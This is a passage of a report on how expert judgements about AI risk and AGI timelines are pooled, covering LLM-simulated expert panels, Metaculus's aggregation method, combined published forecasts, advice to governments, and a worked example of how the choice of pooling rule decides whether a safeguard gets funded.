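| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's answers imply about 13 times as many attempts as the human panel's and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1's. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on criminal activity, such as law enforcement, but gave very different numbers. In the team's earlier comparison with the same human panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, tended to give lower quantities than the humans. It comes from the same company as Opus 4.1 but was given different instructions.

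The third study was about how much melting ice sheets contribute to sea level. Both simulated panels had medians of about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. The study was published before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data.

Other researchers have used simulated panels for broader questions. Bertolotti and Mari's *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), for example, explored how politics, regulation and economic inequality might shape the future of generative AI. It produced scenarios rather than probabilities, so it adds no evidence on accuracy.

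### What simulated experts save

Simulated panels are cheap and fast. For the ransomware scenario, GPT-5.1's panel cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, and Opus 4.1's cost about $76. Human experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one such model, and Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study took three months. Without this time saving, a risk model that needs hundreds of estimates might not be built at all.

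Analysts can also rerun a simulated panel with one thing changed. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations of the ice sheets, GPT-5.1's median forecasts fell by 11% to 28%. Human experts asked again might stay close to their earlier answers, whereas a fresh simulated panel has no earlier answers to influence it. The rerun shows that the estimates respond to new evidence, but not whether they change by the right amount.

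Rerunning a panel also helped to expose an ambiguous question. The material for the ransomware scenario said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Asked for the average ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The human experts had started from $550,000, as intended. Once the researchers reworded the question, every first estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of the intended figure. An organiser could use a simulated panel to find badly worded questions before taking up human experts' time.

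### Shared errors and missing dissenters

Five copies of one language model were trained on the same text, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If, for illustration, the errors of five panellists have a correlation of 0.9, their average is about as informative as 1.1 independent estimates. The same language model also estimates every step in the risk model, so if it generally underestimates criminals, its errors at successive steps will compound instead of cancelling.

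The personas do little to prevent this. In the ransomware study, answers from different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points. Mixing models from different companies would probably add more variety than writing more personas, though these models learn from much of the same published material.

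The small spread of a simulated panel is poor evidence of agreement among experts. In the ransomware study, the first-round spread on Lorenz and Fritz's measure was 0.73 among the humans, 0.49 for Opus 4.1 and 0.10 for GPT-5.1. Feedback reduced these to 0.55, 0.19 and 0.08. The researchers recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between models rather than from the final spread.

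The ransom question shows how a simulated panel can lose a correct minority view. One of Opus 4.1's five personas read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI system. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and said that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That persona then cut its answer to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier and should moderate its view. Dalkey's students had moved towards the median in much the same way. In GPT-5.1's panel, the lone dissenter kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

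The written reasons from Opus 4.1's panel did not include the calculation behind the $165,000. The researchers found it in the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it generates before answering. If an organiser had circulated only the written reasons, the dissenter would not have had the information needed to identify the mistake.

Organisers can try to protect a minority view by writing a persona that holds it, but they then decide both what the dissenter believes and how many dissenters there are. If one simulated expert in five expects disaster, it doesn't follow that a fifth of real experts do. A human panel can include someone with an argument the organisers had never considered. A language model might produce such an argument too, but the small differences between personas suggest that giving the model a new job title is not a reliable way to get one.

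Agreement with human experts is limited evidence that simulated estimates are accurate, because language models learn from what experts have written and may repeat their mistakes. The level of agreement also depends on which experts are chosen. In the malware pilot, the panel simulated by GPT-5.1 came close to the more worried of two human groups. Those groups disagreed by more than 30 points about the most capable AI system, so they cannot both have been right. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, say that their earlier simulated estimates resembled those of more conservative human experts. They hope to test their models by publishing predictions before the results of uplift studies are known, so that researchers can compare both human and simulated estimates with those results.

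## How pooled judgements are used in forecasts and policy

People who use a pooled forecast usually see a date or a percentage, not the individual answers behind it. A journalist who quotes the figure, or a government that compares it with a limit on acceptable risk, relies on someone else's choices about how to combine those answers.

### Dates that move every day

Metaculus publishes some of the most quoted forecasts of AGI. Anyone can sign up and give a probability or draw a curve over possible dates. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the published figure, the Community Prediction, as a time-weighted aggregate of everyone's forecasts.

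The platform calculates its pooled forecast from each person's latest forecast. It numbers these from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. For yes-or-no questions, it publishes the weighted median. For questions about dates, it averages the forecasters' cumulative probability curves using the same weights (a linear pool), and the headline date is where the pooled curve reaches 50%.

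These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If 1,674 people have current forecasts on a question, the newest 55 have half the total weight. The Community Prediction can therefore respond quickly to news, but the number of forecasters is a poor guide to how many people's views it reflects. If the people who update most often expect AGI sooner than the others do, the published date will be too early to represent the whole group.

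For a while after a question opens, nobody can see the Community Prediction, so that the first few answers do not influence the rest. Later forecasters can see it before they answer, unless they choose to hide it, and may move their answers towards it, as Dalkey's students moved theirs towards the median.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second figure, which it described as weighting people by past performance and then extremising. On questions that resolved in 2021, this figure was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. Researchers in the IARPA tournament had found much larger gains from similar adjustments to a simple average.

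One of Metaculus' best-known questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Forecasters predict when a single system will pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and learning to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In February 2025, the median forecast was October 2027, according to Metaculus. It had moved to April 2027 by the end of August 2025 and to August 2028 by 26 July 2026.

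Although the median moved 16 months later in 11 months, the news of those months seems to have made the forecast earlier than it would otherwise have been. A forecast moves later when time passes and the predicted event does not happen, so the shift alone does not show a loss of confidence in rapid progress. The August 2025 curve gave a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, the curve gave about a 36% chance by late July 2026. Removing the months that had passed and rescaling the remaining probability to 100% moves the median to about the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier.

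The median for the "first general AI system", a question with stricter criteria, hardly changed. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. The experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise partly because a platform has to turn AGI into concrete tests, and a narrower target is easier to reach.

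### Pooling forecasts instead of people

Some analysts combine published forecasts. In January 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts of transformative AI, and members of its team gave each one a subjective weight. The forecasts they rated highest in each of three categories disagreed widely. Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when enough computing power will be available to match the brain, had a median of 2052. Tom Davidson's model, which relies mainly on how long researchers have been working on AI, had a median after 2100. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043.

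The weights can matter as much as the forecasts. If one model gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and another gives 10%, weights of 80% and 20% produce a pooled chance of 42%, and reversing the weights produces 18%. Cooke's method would set the weights from each model's record of test scores, but no model of AGI has such a record. Publishing the weights at least lets readers replace them with their own.

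Pooling published forecasts can also count the same evidence twice. Davidson later extended Cotra's approach to model how AI might speed up AI research, and other analysts have rerun both models with newer data. An average that includes several of these gives extra weight to the assumptions they share. Sarma and colleagues call the recent shift towards earlier dates a strong signal because it appears in several independent methods. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors. The surveys, platforms and models all reacted to the same advances in language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

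Forecasts may be about different events. Averaging Cotra's date for transformative AI, a survey's date for machines that can do every task, and Metaculus's date for passing a few tests would not produce a forecast of any of those events.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, does not pool its members' forecasts. Members use a model of AI progress, adjust the results by judgement for what the model leaves out, and publish medians under their own names. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. The year in the title was the scenario's date, not a pooled median, and the authors said at publication that their medians were somewhat later.

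Listing each forecaster's median by name shows who disagrees and who has changed their mind, which a pooled date does not. But readers cannot reproduce an author's final adjustment by running the model, so they have to trust the author's judgement, much as they would in a survey.

### Advice to governments

The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreement mostly in words. The second edition, from February 2026, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. It reports that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, while others think this is likely enough to need serious attention.

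This treatment keeps minority views visible and avoids implying that anyone knows the date. But "some experts" could mean one in 50 or half the field. A minister deciding how much to spend cannot tell which, and has no probability to use in a calculation. Written reports also go out of date quickly. The first edition came out in January 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing faster than an annual report could follow.

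Sarma and colleagues advise treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. In the same way, a government could plan for both AGI in 2029 and AGI in 2050, and look for measures that help in either case, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. Sarma and colleagues would rather have decision-makers understand the rival theories of progress behind the forecasts than average the dates.

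This works well for cheap preparations, but a government choosing between expensive measures still needs to know roughly how likely each scenario is. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, some plausible scenario can justify almost any precaution. They also list drawbacks of acting too early, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

They also recommend conditional questions, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a policy would change that chance. Metaculus's conditional pairs ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. A difference between the two answers may not be an effect of the policy. Forecasters might give catastrophe an 8% chance if governments sign an AI treaty and 5% if they don't, because governments are more likely to sign one when AI looks dangerous. The treaty could still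 reduce the risk. Metaculus can also score only one half of each pair, since it annuls the half whose condition did not come true.

The third recommendation is to decide in advance which developments should make a government reconsider its plans. Two examples are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is decades away.

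Sarma and colleagues warn against using milestones as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. People also dispute what a milestone means once a system reaches it. A milestone that triggers a review is easier to defend than one that triggers a particular law, but the review achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

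The response should also depend on the subject. Sarma and colleagues propose basing security measures on the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, even before release, because a dangerous system is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, as long as governments have already set up the schemes to deliver it.

The researchers missed some errors when they checked the RAND review. One passage attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is based on "most human professions", to Grace and colleagues' survey. A footnote says that Metaculus forecasts in 2025 put both weak and strong AGI five years away, but in February of that year the median forecast for strong AGI was more than seven years away. These mistakes do not undermine the review's advice, but anyone quoting its dates should check them first.

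### From 10% to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues go beyond their panel's forecasts to judge what society should accept. They write in their discussion that "many" risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable, but in their conclusion they write that "most" would.

For risks to life, the claim holds even if the panel's figures are far too high. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 100 times that limit. The panel also set its threshold for catastrophe much higher, at a million deaths.

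By the same standard, however, a 5% chance of a million deaths is also far over the limit, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations. The 10% threshold, which 18 risks reached, therefore does not separate the risks society can accept from those it can't.

The argument is much weaker for financial losses. The panel's $100 billion threshold is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and a limit on deaths doesn't help decide whether a 10% chance of such a loss is acceptable. Each panellist gave one probability covering both kinds of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% reflects the risk of deaths.

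Judging a risk intolerable also does not settle how to respond to it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They cite the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. That calculation needs a single probability, so the choice of pooling rule can determine the policy.

### When the median changes the decision

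Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe costing $100 billion. It asks 100 experts how likely the catastrophe is without the safeguard. Seventy say 1% and 30 say 30%. If the government cares only about expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of catastrophe is above 4%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled chance | Expected saving | Buy the safeguard? |
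|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $0.5 billion | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.0% | $1.5 billion | No |
| Linear pool | 9.7% | $4.9 billion | Yes |

A government that sees only the median estimate of 1% will reject the safeguard. That would be right if all 100 experts had said 1%, but the median doesn't show whether they did.

The linear pool treats the minority's share of the panel as the chance that the minority is right. This may be too high, since the 30 may have misread the question or may work in a field that attracts worried people. But if one of the two groups is right, the safeguard is still worth buying as long as the minority has slightly more than a 10% chance of being that group.

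Finding out why the experts disagree would be better still. If the minority has a 30% chance of being right, buying the safeguard straight away gives an expected net gain of about $2.9 billion. If the government could first learn which group was right, it would buy the safeguard only when needed, and the expected gain would rise to $3.9 billion. No real inquiry would fully settle the question, but even a partial answer could be worth far more than the cost of another round of questionnaires. A government that had seen only the median of 1% would not know that the experts disagreed.
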